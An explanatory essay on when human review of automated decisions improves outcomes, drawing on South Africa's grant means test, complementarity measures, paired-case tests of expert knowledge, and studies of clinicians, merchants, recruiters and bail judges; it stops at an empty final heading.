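# When human review of automated decisions improves outcomes

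## What is human review, and what should it be compared with?

Human review means that a person examines an automated system's decision or recommendation and has the power to change it. The system may be a fixed rule, a statistical model or an AI. According to *The right to human decision*, governments with authority over most of the world's population have endorsed a right to such review for important decisions. Whether review improves decisions depends on what one compares the reviewed decisions with.

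South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, for example, pays R370 (about US$23) a month to about 8 million adults with little or no income (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). An applicant whose monthly income exceeds R624 does not qualify. The social security agency looks her up in government databases and runs an automated check on that month's deposits into her bank account. If the deposits exceed R624, the agency refuses the claim. Twala (2025), the High Court judge who heard a challenge to these rules in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, objected that the check takes no account of why the money arrived.

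Suppose an applicant earns R400 from odd jobs and lets a cousin who has no bank account receive R900 through hers. The system is a rule that adds up the deposits and compares the sum with R624. It counts R1,300, so the agency turns her down, though she has R400 to live on. She can appeal to a tribunal, and a tribunal member who replaced the refusal with a grant would be making an override. Her case is an exception, meaning one to which the usual rule does not properly apply. Loans are another; Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar, gives both examples in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). If the applicant could explain whose money it was, the tribunal member would have private information, meaning facts about the case that the system lacks. A member who had seen thousands of bank statements might also have tacit knowledge, in this case a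 sense that the money was only passing through, without being able to state a rule for spotting it.

The regulations bar the applicant from submitting anything on appeal that she did not submit with her application. The tribunal member can change the decision but has almost nothing new to base a change on. The government conceded in court that the procedure needed broadening.

In other cases, the reviewer may lack the power to change the decision. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an algorithm that the English exams regulator used to set school grades in 2020. An outside advisory group observed but could not change how the regulator applied it, so the group's role was not human review in the sense used here. Polish job centres are harder to classify. Advisers there could formally override a program that sorted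 unemployed people into categories, but some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

A reviewer with both power and information can still give the system's output too much or too little weight. An official who confirms a refusal because the computer produced it, despite a letter explaining the deposit, shows automation bias. Dismissing a record of a regular monthly salary out of distrust for computers is automation neglect.

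### Five forms of review

The grant tribunal hears appeals, one of five common forms of human review. These forms differ in who picks the cases a person reviews and in whether that person acts before the decision takes effect.

In the most thorough form of human review, a person approves or rejects every decision. In the practitioner's guide *Human in the loop*, Gerlach (2026) recommends this for high-stakes work such as diagnoses, legal judgments and financial approvals. The reviewer can in principle catch any error, but reviewing every case adds delay and takes up paid staff time even when the system was right.

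An office can instead use selective automation, in which the system decides some cases alone and sends the rest to people. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that alerts an official when income records conflict with what the applicant declared. This approach depends on sorting cases correctly, because mistakes the system makes with high confidence never reach a person. The South African bank check used only sums of money, so it could not mark the cousin's R900 as doubtful. The EDPS warns that automated systems often cannot reliably assess the limits of their own abilities, and that some cannot hand a case over even when their uncertainty is high.

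With appeals, the people affected by the decisions choose which cases are reviewed. They know the facts and have a reason to complain, but nobody appeals against a grant that the agency should have refused. Appeals are also slow. Twala thought the wait would harm applicants even if the tribunal could hear new evidence.

Checking a random sample of decisions, say 200 of a month's 100,000, corrects hardly any errors directly, but it lets reviewers estimate the system's error rate without the bias of checking only doubtful or disputed cases. Bannerman's *Human in the loop framework* lists random sampling as a method of quality assurance.

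In the remaining arrangement, a person watches a process as it runs and can stop it. The watcher has to notice trouble and act within seconds, possibly after hours in which nothing has happened. The safety driver in an Uber self-driving car had this job when the car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The EDPS recounts that investigators found she had been watching a television show on her phone.

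Practitioners use "human in the loop" when a person approves every decision and "human on the loop" when a person supervises a running process, though many writers use "human in the loop" for any of the five kinds of human review.

### Person, system and combination

A well-known example in favour of human review is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 received an alert of five incoming American missiles and correctly judged it false. The detection system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* retells the story but warns against relying on a single case, since nobody knows how often warning systems correctly gave no alert.

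A rescue like Petrov's shows that a reviewer can help. To learn whether reviewers help on balance, we need to look at all the cases, including bad overrides, and compare how often the person alone, the system alone, and the two together are right. Here are invented figures for two benefit offices that each decide 1,000 claims.

| | Person alone | System alone | System's errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Person and system together |
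|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 80% | 90% | 40 | 80 | 86% |
| Office B | 80% | 90% | 60 | 30 | 93% |

Office A's review could easily be mistaken for a success. Its staff decide better with the system than without it, getting 86% of decisions right instead of 80%, but the office would get 90% right if staff left the system's decisions alone. The review would also seem successful to anyone who looked only at the 40 system errors that reviewers catch, out of 100, and not at the 80 correct decisions they overturn.

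Office B has what researchers call complementarity, or synergy: person and system together do better than either alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition in terms of error. If L stands for the error of each party, complementarity requires

L(together) < min{L(person), L(system)}.

Office A fails this test and passes a weaker one, called augmentation, which asks only that the combination beat the unaided person.

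For yes-or-no decisions, accuracy with review equals the system's accuracy, plus the share of decisions that reviewers correct, minus the share they change from right to wrong. Review is therefore more accurate than the system alone only if more than half of the overrides are right. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a closely related result in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* If the system is more accurate than the person, and any answer they agree on becomes the final decision, the two complement each other exactly when the person is right more often than wrong in siding against the system.

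They also calculated the three scores for seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer, and then made a final decision. In one, which followed the same pattern as office A, radiologists classifying knee injuries on MRI scans were right 76% of the time alone, the AI 80%, and the radiologists with the AI 77%. The published counts cover 1,548 judgements. The final decisions corrected 203 of the AI's errors but rejected 249 of its correct answers, which left the radiologists with the AI less accurate than the AI alone. The AI in that study was simulated, so the result is evidence about how radiologists handle advice, not about the quality of any product. In a study of bowel lesions on video, with a real AI tool, endoscopists scored 77% alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 80%. Complementarity appeared in three of the seven studies, and in the other four the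 AI alone had outscored the clinicians alone.

A person and a model together can also outperform the better of the two outside medicine. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with the help of a language model averaged 0.534 on the study's performance scale, against 0.484 for the better of person and model working separately. The "person alone" already had recommendations from a conventional planning algorithm, so it is worth checking what "alone" means in any such comparison. These successes are not typical. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports that, on average across 106 experiments, human-AI combinations did better than unaided people but worse than the better of the two alone.

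The right comparison depends on the decision an office is making. To decide whether to give its staff an automated system, it needs to compare their decisions with and without the system. If it already has the system and is deciding whether to keep paying reviewers, it needs to compare reviewed decisions with those the system makes alone. Studies that report only the first comparison cannot be used to decide whether to keep the reviewers.

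Ferrario and colleagues point out that a person and a system that both perform poorly can still pass the stricter test by doing slightly better together, for example by scoring 55% and 56% alone and 58% combined. The test also doesn't measure the size of the gain or the resources the interaction used, and results can improve overall while getting worse for some group of people.

### What counts as a right decision

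All these scores are based on the assumptions that someone can tell right decisions from wrong ones and that the two kinds of wrong decision matter equally, but often neither is true.

A false positive is a detection of something that is absent, and a false negative is a failure to detect something that is present. The bank check is meant to detect disqualifying income, so an eligible applicant who is turned away is a false positive, and someone with an undeclared cash wage who passes is a false negative. The two sides in the South African case emphasized different errors. The applicants cited a 2021 estimate by a university research unit that the grant system, relying on out-of-date government records, wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible claimants, or about 35%. The National Treasury stressed fraud and payments to people outside the target group, and defended the later bank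 check as the most reliable proof of means available. Two systems with the same accuracy can make these errors in very different proportions, and a reviewer can reduce one kind while increasing the other.

Many systems attach a probability to their output. The probability is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted outcome occurs, so about 70 of every 100 claims given a 70% chance of being ineligible should turn out to be ineligible. Selective automation often uses these probabilities to choose which cases people see, but calibration alone isn't enough for this. A system that is right 66% of the time and reports 66% confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence is no help in choosing which cases to check. Confidence helps when it is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were all 66% accurate and differed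 only in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more the person and the AI together improved on the better of the two alone.

To score anybody, researchers need a reference standard, which is the best available judgement of the right answer. For a scan, it might be the agreed opinion of several specialists who have also seen the patient's later tests. The reference standard can itself be disputed, as it was in the grant case. The agency counted nearly any deposit as income, and by that standard it was correct to refuse the woman over her cousin's R900. In January 2025, Twala held that income means money received regularly from work or investments, which makes the same refusal an error. The ruling therefore lowered the software's accuracy even though its code had not changed. A successful government appeal could raise it again. The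 Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case in August 2026 but had not ruled by late November, Damons reports.

A court can see whether a defendant it released appeared for trial, but not whether a defendant it jailed would have appeared. This is the problem of selective labels, in which the decision itself determines which outcomes anyone can observe. It makes human review especially hard to study, because when a judge overrides a recommendation to release and jails the defendant, no later event can show whether the override was a mistake.

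### The arguments for and against

Supporters of review make three arguments. Reviewers have knowledge the system lacks, whether private facts about a case or skills they cannot put into rules. They can recognise exceptions the system's rules do not cover. And they can apply values, such as mercy, that are hard to write down.

Critics object that human review takes time and money, and that reviewers overturn some correct decisions. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that an organisation with enough staff to review every decision faithfully could have had them make the decisions in the first place.

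## What can a reviewer know that the system does not?

A tribunal member might have tacit knowledge and private information that the bank check lacks. The arguments for these two advantages differ, although people often call both "tacit". A better system could replace one more easily than the other.

### Skills and local facts

The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi began *The Tacit Dimension* from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier essay *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives several examples. A cyclist keeps her balance but cannot explain how, and may believe a wrong explanation. People recognise an acquaintance at a glance, although any description they gave would fit millions of strangers. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the knowledge is useless until they learn to apply it at the bedside.

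Polanyi also cites an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People came to expect the shock when those syllables appeared, but when asked to identify the syllables, they picked the wrong ones. A reviewer might likewise judge a case correctly but misidentify her reasons. An office that rejects every override that lacks a convincing written explanation may lose some good ones.

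*The Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), argues against central economic planning and is concerned with facts rather than skills. Hayek thought that much of what keeps an economy running is knowledge of particular times and places, such as a shipper's knowledge that a steamer is about to sail half empty. Planners work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details. A decision may depend on those details, so Hayek wanted to leave it to the "man on the spot". The South African bank check lumps deposits together in the same way.

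Hayek thought the man on the spot needs news of the wider economy as well as his local knowledge, and that prices supply this news in condensed form. A manufacturer who sees the price of tin rise uses less of it without having to know why. A risk score can similarly inform a reviewer who has studied one claim closely but has never seen the 100,000 others. Hayek's argument therefore supports giving the score to someone who knows the case rather than ignoring the score.

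In 2014 the economist David Autor applied Polanyi's idea to computers. Programmers traditionally had to write down every step of a task, so they struggled to automate work that people do without knowing the steps. Autor named this difficulty Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain why tasks that call for judgement and common sense had been harder to automate than routine clerical work. He also suggested that machines might get round it by inferring the rules from examples.

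### What a system can learn from examples

Polanyi's description of teaching helps explain why a program can learn what people know but cannot state. A teacher who cannot define something points to examples of it, and the pupil has to discover what the teacher could not say. A machine-learning program also works from examples, and it has far more of them than a pupil does.

Medical diagnosis was one of Polanyi's main examples of a skill that people cannot fully explain. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared three radiologists with eight computer models on 500 chest X-rays. The models had learned from 224,316 other images. The radiologists and the models did about equally well overall at detecting atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. A reviewer's inability to explain her skill is therefore no longer much reason to think a machine cannot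 match it.

Other things are also called tacit knowledge, and machine learning helps less with some of them. Preston (2022), a philosopher, argues that even Polanyi's own cases do not all follow one pattern. Four kinds of knowledge matter for human review: skills that people cannot state, facts that nobody recorded, awareness that the system has the wrong target, and awareness that conditions have changed.

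A system can learn a skill that people haven't put into words if its inputs contain the cues they use. Polanyi describes how Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only after seeing him walk on film. A program trained on still photographs could not learn to recognise him by his gait, however many photographs it had.

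More training cannot give the software a fact that nobody recorded. Old bank statements would not show that the R900 belonged to the applicant's cousin. Someone has to ask the applicant, or the agency has to add a question to its form. Once the agency adds the question, the software can use the answer too, so the reviewer has an advantage only while the information is missing from the records.

A wrong target is harder to notice, because the system may be predicting it accurately. Suppose a university trains a model to predict which students will fail to re-enrol. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) studied advisers' notes at Georgia State University and found that students sometimes left for a college that suited them better or for a valuable opportunity elsewhere. The model would count these students as failures, and more data of the same kind would only make it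 better at predicting the wrong outcome. Someone has to choose a different target and collect records of who met it.

People can also learn of a change before it appears in any data. A tribunal member who read the January 2025 ruling on social grants knew that day that the agency's definition of income was in doubt. A model trained on the agency's past refusals would have kept applying the old definition until someone retrained it or gave it the ruling. Software that monitors incoming cases for changes, such as a jump in average deposits, would have missed this one because the deposits looked the same and only their legal meaning had changed.

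### When a reviewer's intuition deserves trust

Some reviewers feel they know something when they do not. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, a critic of expert judgement, and Gary Klein, an admirer of it, published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. They agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for some signs to predict what will happen, and the person must have had long practice with good feedback.

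Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. A baby developing a serious infection tends to show early signs, and the nurse soon finds out whether she was right. Kahneman and Klein describe research in which experienced nurses detected infections before blood tests did, though at first they could not say how. Interviewers later identified many of the signs by asking the nurses about particular babies.

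Stock pickers fail the first condition. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have bid up its price. Years of practice can make a stock picker more confident without making her more accurate, and Kahneman and Klein warned against taking confidence as evidence of accuracy. But their conditions apply to intuition, not to private facts. A stock picker who learns of a secret takeover bid from a phone call has valuable information, even without years of practice.

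Reviewers and learning programs both need regular patterns and recorded outcomes to develop good judgment. The reviewers with the most trustworthy intuition may therefore have the skills that a program can most easily learn, provided it gets the same information. But a program connected only to a heart monitor gets much less information than a nurse who sees and handles the baby.

### A test with paired cases

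A reviewer can know something the system does not, even if the system is more accurate. Suppose that how ill a patient is can be determined from a blood test, which both the doctor and the system can use, and a symptom that only the doctor sees. The system uses the exact test result, while the doctor registers only whether each of the two is high or low. The system may well make fewer errors, but the doctor's opinion still contains information about the symptom. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical version of this example and introduces a test that can detect such information.

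The test asks whether people's judgements still predict the outcome among cases that the system cannot tell apart. Let X stand for the system's inputs, Y for the outcome and Ŷ for the person's judgement. The researchers try to reject the hypothesis

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X,

which means that for anyone who already has X, the person's judgement adds nothing to a prediction of Y.

Suppose a reviewer judged pairs of grant applicants with identical bank records. In 12 pairs, she approved one applicant and refused the other, and a later investigation found exactly one of the two eligible. If she knew only the bank records, she would pick the eligible applicant in about 6 of the 12 pairs. If she picked correctly in 10, she probably knew something more, because guessing would do that well only about 2% of the time. Pairs in which both applicants got the same decision, or both turned out to be eligible, don't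 show whether she knew more, because swapping the two decisions would leave the number of errors unchanged.

Alur and colleagues use a computer to randomly swap decisions within pairs, creating, say, 1,000 shuffled sets of data, and count how often a shuffled set contains fewer errors than the real one. When exact matches run out, they pair the most similar cases instead, which makes a false alarm more likely. With exact matches, the system's inputs are the same for both members of a pair, so skill at interpreting those inputs cannot explain a positive result, and the person must have had some other source of information.

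### Emergency patients with internal bleeding

The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Doctors had to admit each patient or send them home. A standard checklist, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, rates the risk from 0 to 23 using nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. It omits some things a doctor can learn by asking, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse.

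In the study, a patient counted as needing admission if she required an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return to hospital within 30 days. About 42% of patients met this standard. The table compares the doctors' decisions with two simple rules based on the score.

| | Patients admitted | Decisions that were right | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who did not |
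|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Admitting everyone who scores above 1 looks slightly better than leaving the choice to doctors. The higher cut-off gives the right decision most often, but using it would mean sending home 27% of the patients who needed care, which few hospitals would accept.

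Yet the doctors knew things that the score left out. Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical entries for all nine facts. In 44 of these pairs, the doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and exactly one of the two needed admission. The doctors admitted the right patient in 42 of the 44.

Such a result would almost never happen by chance, so it is strong evidence that doctors had extra knowledge. It is weaker evidence that the knowledge helped much, since it made a visible difference in only about 4% of pairs. That share is low partly because doctors admitted nearly everyone, which left few pairs in which they had treated matching patients differently.

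The outcome measure may also make the doctors' decisions look better than they were. Admitted patients may be more likely to have an urgent procedure simply because they are in the hospital, and the procedure then counts as proof that they needed admission. Alur and colleagues point out that a different specialist usually decides on procedures, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

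The result also applies only to the nine facts in the score. No algorithm could extract the doctors' extra information from those facts, but an AI that read the patient's whole medical record might find some of it. The record may not mention blood thinners, though, if the patient has rarely seen a doctor.

### X-rays that look alike to every model

Two X-rays are almost never identical, so the 2024 study replaced matched pairs with larger groups of cases that the available models could not tell apart. All eight models diagnosed a collapsed lung in 148 of the 500 patients, or 29.6%. Within this group, only the radiologists' answers helped separate the ill from the healthy, and all three radiologists outperformed every model on a measure based on correlation.

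The radiologists would have been right only about half the time, or less, if they had overruled the models. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 patients and wrongly cleared 17, a net gain of one right answer. The second correctly cleared 20 and wrongly cleared 29, and the third correctly cleared 8 and wrongly cleared 7.

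The same opinions are more useful for adjusting a probability. In this group, 72% of patients had a collapsed lung, so without a radiologist that is the best estimate for each of them. The share was 79% among patients the first radiologist judged to have one and 49% among those the radiologist cleared. A clinic could use those figures to decide who needs another scan, without treating either the radiologist's or the model's judgment as final.

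Alur and colleagues prove that such adjustments help whenever judgements and outcomes vary together within a group. The adjusted prediction has a mean squared error at least 4c² lower than any of the models, where c is the covariance between judgements and outcomes in the group, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. The full result makes a small allowance for any predictive power the models still have within the group. For the first radiologist, c is about 0.055. Predicting 72% for everyone gives a squared error of 0.203, and using the radiologist's opinion lowers it by at least 0.012, or about 6%.

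The radiologists worked from the X-rays alone, and doctors who also knew the patients' histories might have added more. But the reference standard was the majority opinion of five other radiologists, so the three may have scored well partly because they shared their colleagues' habits.

Alur and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task that needs no medical training. People looked at photographs of groups that had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. A model that used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72% of the time, against 67% for the best set of human guessers. The human guesses still helped predict success among photographs that the model rated alike. Presumably people noticed details that the 33 features did not capture, perhaps expressions or posture.

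### Advisers at Georgia State University

The test is harder to interpret when the person, like a college adviser, is trying to change the outcome as well as predict it. A trial at eleven American universities randomly assigned about 5,000 low-income or first-generation students to an extra adviser, who helped them plan their degrees and followed up alerts from a computer system. A similar number of students received only the usual advising. According to Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, 70% of each group had graduated after six years. At Georgia State, the only university to run the programme for all six years, the graduation rate was seven percentage points higher among students assigned an extra adviser. The trial compared the whole programme with ordinary advising, so it cannot show what advisers added to the alerts.

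Schechtman and colleagues went back to the Georgia State records to look for the advisers' contribution. They found that roughly two-thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly based on context that the algorithm lacked, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), a study of college admissions.

The records covered 3,507 meetings with 424 students. After each meeting, advisers marked which of 20 kinds of action they had taken, such as correcting a student's timetable. Schechtman and colleagues paired students who had similar records on entering the university, then used a version of the paired test to see whether each kind of action predicted students' grades that term or whether they returned the next term. Five of the 20 did, and they made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions, or 67%.

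The 67% therefore includes every action of a kind that passed the test, whatever the adviser knew in each case. One of the five kinds was recommending a timetable, which advisers did for most students by default. This recommendation predicted that a student would return next term, perhaps because the students who asked about timetables already planned to return.

To show that an adviser used extra knowledge well, researchers would have to establish that the action helped, that the adviser chose it because of a circumstance missing from the algorithm's data, and that it helped more because of that circumstance. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of inputs, actions and outcomes alone are not enough to establish all three. An action may predict grades simply because it changes them. Three of the five kinds of action predicted worse grades, which could mean that advisers had identified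 students in trouble or that their advice did harm.

The researchers also lacked the system's risk scores, so they tested the advisers against the students' entry records. An alert system that tracked grades through the term may already have had some of the context missing from those records.

The advisers' notes give more direct evidence. One adviser looked for classes close together because a student's health condition made long walks difficult. Another wrote that a student was at college because of pressure from their father, and the adviser planned to find classes that might inspire the student. These facts shaped the advice, though the notes cannot show how much it helped.

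Much of the other context was more ordinary. The researchers counted 166 reasons that advisers gave for urging a student to book an appointment, and 109 of them concerned low engagement, typically a missed appointment or a failure to make one. A university could record those and feed them into its alert system, but a father's expectations are harder to record. Schechtman and colleagues allow that a language model might gather some information of this kind by talking to students, but they think students may need a relationship with an adviser before they disclose anything sensitive.

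## Do people override the system in the right cases?

The emergency doctors knew things that the bleeding score left out, but a reviewer with extra knowledge can still overrule a system in the wrong cases. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl gave what became the standard example of a good override. A formula based on facts such as a man's age and habits gives him a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. An observer who learns that he has just broken his leg should override the formula.

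The formula omits broken legs because too few people in the data would have had one for a statistician to estimate the effect. The observer doesn't need an estimate, since she knows that people with freshly broken legs stay at home. She can also check that the leg is broken, and she can be sure the formula has not already counted it. Most grounds for an override are weaker. A caseworker may sense that a father is hiding something, but she could be wrong, and even if she is right, the secret may have no bearing on how he treats his children.

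In 1957 Meehl advised overruling a formula when the reason was as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom. CogSci Summaries, a website that condenses research papers, quotes a warning he later published with Robyn Dawes and David Faust: "When operating freely, clinicians apparently identify too many 'exceptions'".

Reviewers often override the system in the wrong cases, partly because "broken legs", the unusual facts that justify an override, are rare. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 cases contain a broken leg and a reviewer recognises all five. If she also mistakes a harmless oddity for a broken leg in 2% of the other cases, she will make about 25 overrides, 20 of them unjustified. Nearly every case has something odd about it, so a conscientious reviewer will keep finding apparent reasons to override.

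Later research supported Meehl's doubts about expert forecasts. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and four colleagues combined 136 studies that compared experts with formulas in predicting health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts in 6% to 16%. The experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, although one might expect interviews to help them notice what a formula misses.

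These studies compared experts' judgments with formulas' answers. An expert who sees the formula's answer and only occasionally changes it might still do better than the formula alone, depending on how often the changes are right.

### How many overrides must be right

Recall that overrides of yes-or-no decisions reduce the number of errors only if more than half of them are right. If a reviewer makes n overrides and a share p of them are right, the number of errors changes by

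n(1 − p) − np = n(1 − 2p).

Here are two invented reviewers who each check 1,000 decisions.

| | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent overrider | 60 | 20 | 40 | 20 more |
| Sparing overrider | 25 | 18 | 7 | 11 fewer |

The frequent overrider catches slightly more of the system's errors but leaves the office worse off than if she had approved everything.

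One kind of error often does more harm than the other. Let a be the loss from leaving the system's error in place and b the loss from the error that a wrong override creates. Overrides reduce the total loss if pa is greater than (1 − p)b, which means

p > b / (a + b).

Suppose that sending home a patient who needs treatment does nine times as much harm as admitting one who doesn't. A doctor who changes "send home" to "admit" then reduces harm overall if she is right more than 10% of the time, but when she changes "admit" to "send home", she has to be right more than 90% of the time. An office checking whether its overrides help should therefore measure their accuracy separately for each direction.

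The reviewer who overrides often can also reduce harm overall if the errors she corrects are worse than the ones she creates. If they would have done three times as much harm each, she breaks even when 25% of her overrides are right. Hers are right 33% of the time, so they prevent a net 20 units of harm, compared with 47 for the reviewer who overrides sparingly.

The same calculation works for any group of overrides. A reviewer who is right in 70% of her overrides might be right in 90% of those based on documents and 30% of those based on hunches. If the losses are equal, she should keep overriding based on documents and stop overriding based on hunches. None of these break-even shares includes the cost of the review.

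### Merchants and recruiters

To count right and wrong overrides, an organisation has to know what would have happened without them. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes how a chain of American car-parts shops found this out by experiment. The chain's software flagged poorly selling products for removal from the shelves. Its merchants, who decide what each shop stocks, rejected more than half of the recommendations and kept the products.

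Two business-school professors, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha, ran a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products. The chain followed the merchants' overrides in some shops and ignored them in others, chosen at random. Shops that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable. Because the chain tried both decisions, selective labels were not a problem.

For products new to the market, though, the overrides raised profit by more than 23%. They lost money on mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority of the stock. Kesavan and Kushwaha attribute the difference to information about demand. The software had no sales history for a new part, but the merchants could learn about demand from their suppliers. Car dealers handle repairs during the warranty period, so a new part sells through dealers before it sells in shops. Manufacturers know how many the dealers buy,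 and merchants told the researchers they often discussed this with suppliers. For an old part, the software had years of sales data.

A merchant's knowledge may be more useful if she can enter it before the system decides. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a newer experiment in which merchants at a spare-parts chain could change the sales forecasts used by an inventory algorithm. Profit was 4.92% higher than with full automation. A merchant who has heard that a part will sell well can raise its forecast and let the algorithm work out how many to stock. However, the two experiments involved different decisions, so they don't prove that changing inputs works better than changing outputs.

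Few employers run such experiments. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) instead compared recruiters who often overruled a job test with recruiters who seldom did. The 15 firms in the study hired for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and recruiters could hire whomever they preferred. The firms badly wanted staff who would stay, because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 25%.

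The researchers counted an override whenever a recruiter hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. A recruiter's override rate was the number of overrides divided by the most the recruiter could have made with the same applicants and vacancies, and it averaged 22%. Recruiters whose override rate was one standard deviation above the average hired people who stayed for about 6% less time, even after the researchers accounted for location and the mix of applicants. If recruiters had overruled the test only when they knew better, those who did so most often should have hired the people who stayed longest.

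Nobody can observe how long rejected applicants would have stayed, but recruiters sometimes passed over an applicant one month and hired her later, which allows a partial check. Among applicants passed over for a red one, greens stayed 14% longer than the red applicant and yellows stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer than the yellow, a difference small enough to be chance. This check leaves out applicants who were never hired.

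The firms' records also omitted job offers, so a yellow applicant hired after every green applicant had turned the job down would look like an override. The main result held among groups with enough green applicants to fill every vacancy, where this should have happened less often. Recruiters might also have accepted shorter stays to get faster workers. But Hoffman and colleagues had output figures for a quarter of the hires, and found no sign among them that overrides brought in more productive people.

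This evidence counts against frequent overrides in jobs of this kind. It doesn't show that the firms should have banned overrides, because recruiters who rarely overrode the system may have had good reasons when they did.

### Bail judges

Selective labels are a bigger problem in bail decisions, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 62 judges who decided 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. A points system rated each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

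By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended. Even with such a clear goal, we can learn almost nothing about whether overrides help from the released defendants alone. The share of judges who did worse than the system could be anywhere from 0%, if every jailed defendant would have committed misconduct, to 98%, if none would have.

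Angelova and colleagues narrowed the range by using the court's shift schedule. Judges on comparable shifts saw similar defendants, but some judges released many more than others. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released. They then extended the trend line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone were released. They repeated this for defendants below each of several risk scores to estimate what would have happened if the system had chosen whom to release.

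Each judge was compared with the system at the judge's own release rate. A judge who released 85% of defendants, for instance, was compared with the system releasing the 85% it rated safest. A judge who was more lenient than the system but ranked defendants by risk in the same way would have the same misconduct rate as the system and would not count as mistaken.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the system. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though this estimate is rough, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. On average, the judges' choices added 2.4 percentage points to the misconduct rate, which was 15.9% among the people they released. If they had released everyone, the rate would have been an estimated 14.7%. If that estimate is right, the people the judges jailed were safer on average than those they freed, but the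 1.2-point difference is only slightly larger than the estimate's standard error of one point.

The other 10% of judges beat the system. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half, so their success was probably not just luck.

All these figures depend on the researchers having extended the line correctly. They also used a more cautious method, extending it only as far as the most lenient judge and considering the best and worst possible outcomes for the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the system. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only arrests for violent crimes, so the judges were not accepting more of one kind of misconduct to reduce another.

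Results elsewhere depend on the quality of the system. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores in criminal courts. In one study it covers, a common score called the Public Safety Assessment made more errors than judges working without it, apparently because it recommended cash bail too readily. A judge who overrules a system like that is more likely to be correcting an error than one who overrules a more accurate system.

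The same study used data from the first randomised trial of a risk score in court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed it 70% of the time but made about as many errors as judges who did not see it. This is good evidence that giving judges the score changed little, but comparing judges with and without the score does not show whether a court should let judges override it.

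Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also warn about omitted payoffs, which are reasons for a decision that the researcher's measure of success leaves out. When judges in Virginia departed from a sentencing tool's advice, they tended to give shorter sentences to some defendants because of age, marriage or employment, and longer ones to Black defendants. A sentencing judge may properly consider punishment and deterrence as well as the risk of another crime. Rearrest figures alone therefore cannot show that a lenient override was a mistake, since judges sometimes override the tool because of their values rather than their predictions. The bail study largely avoids this problem because the law gave its judges a single goal.

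### What the better judges did differently

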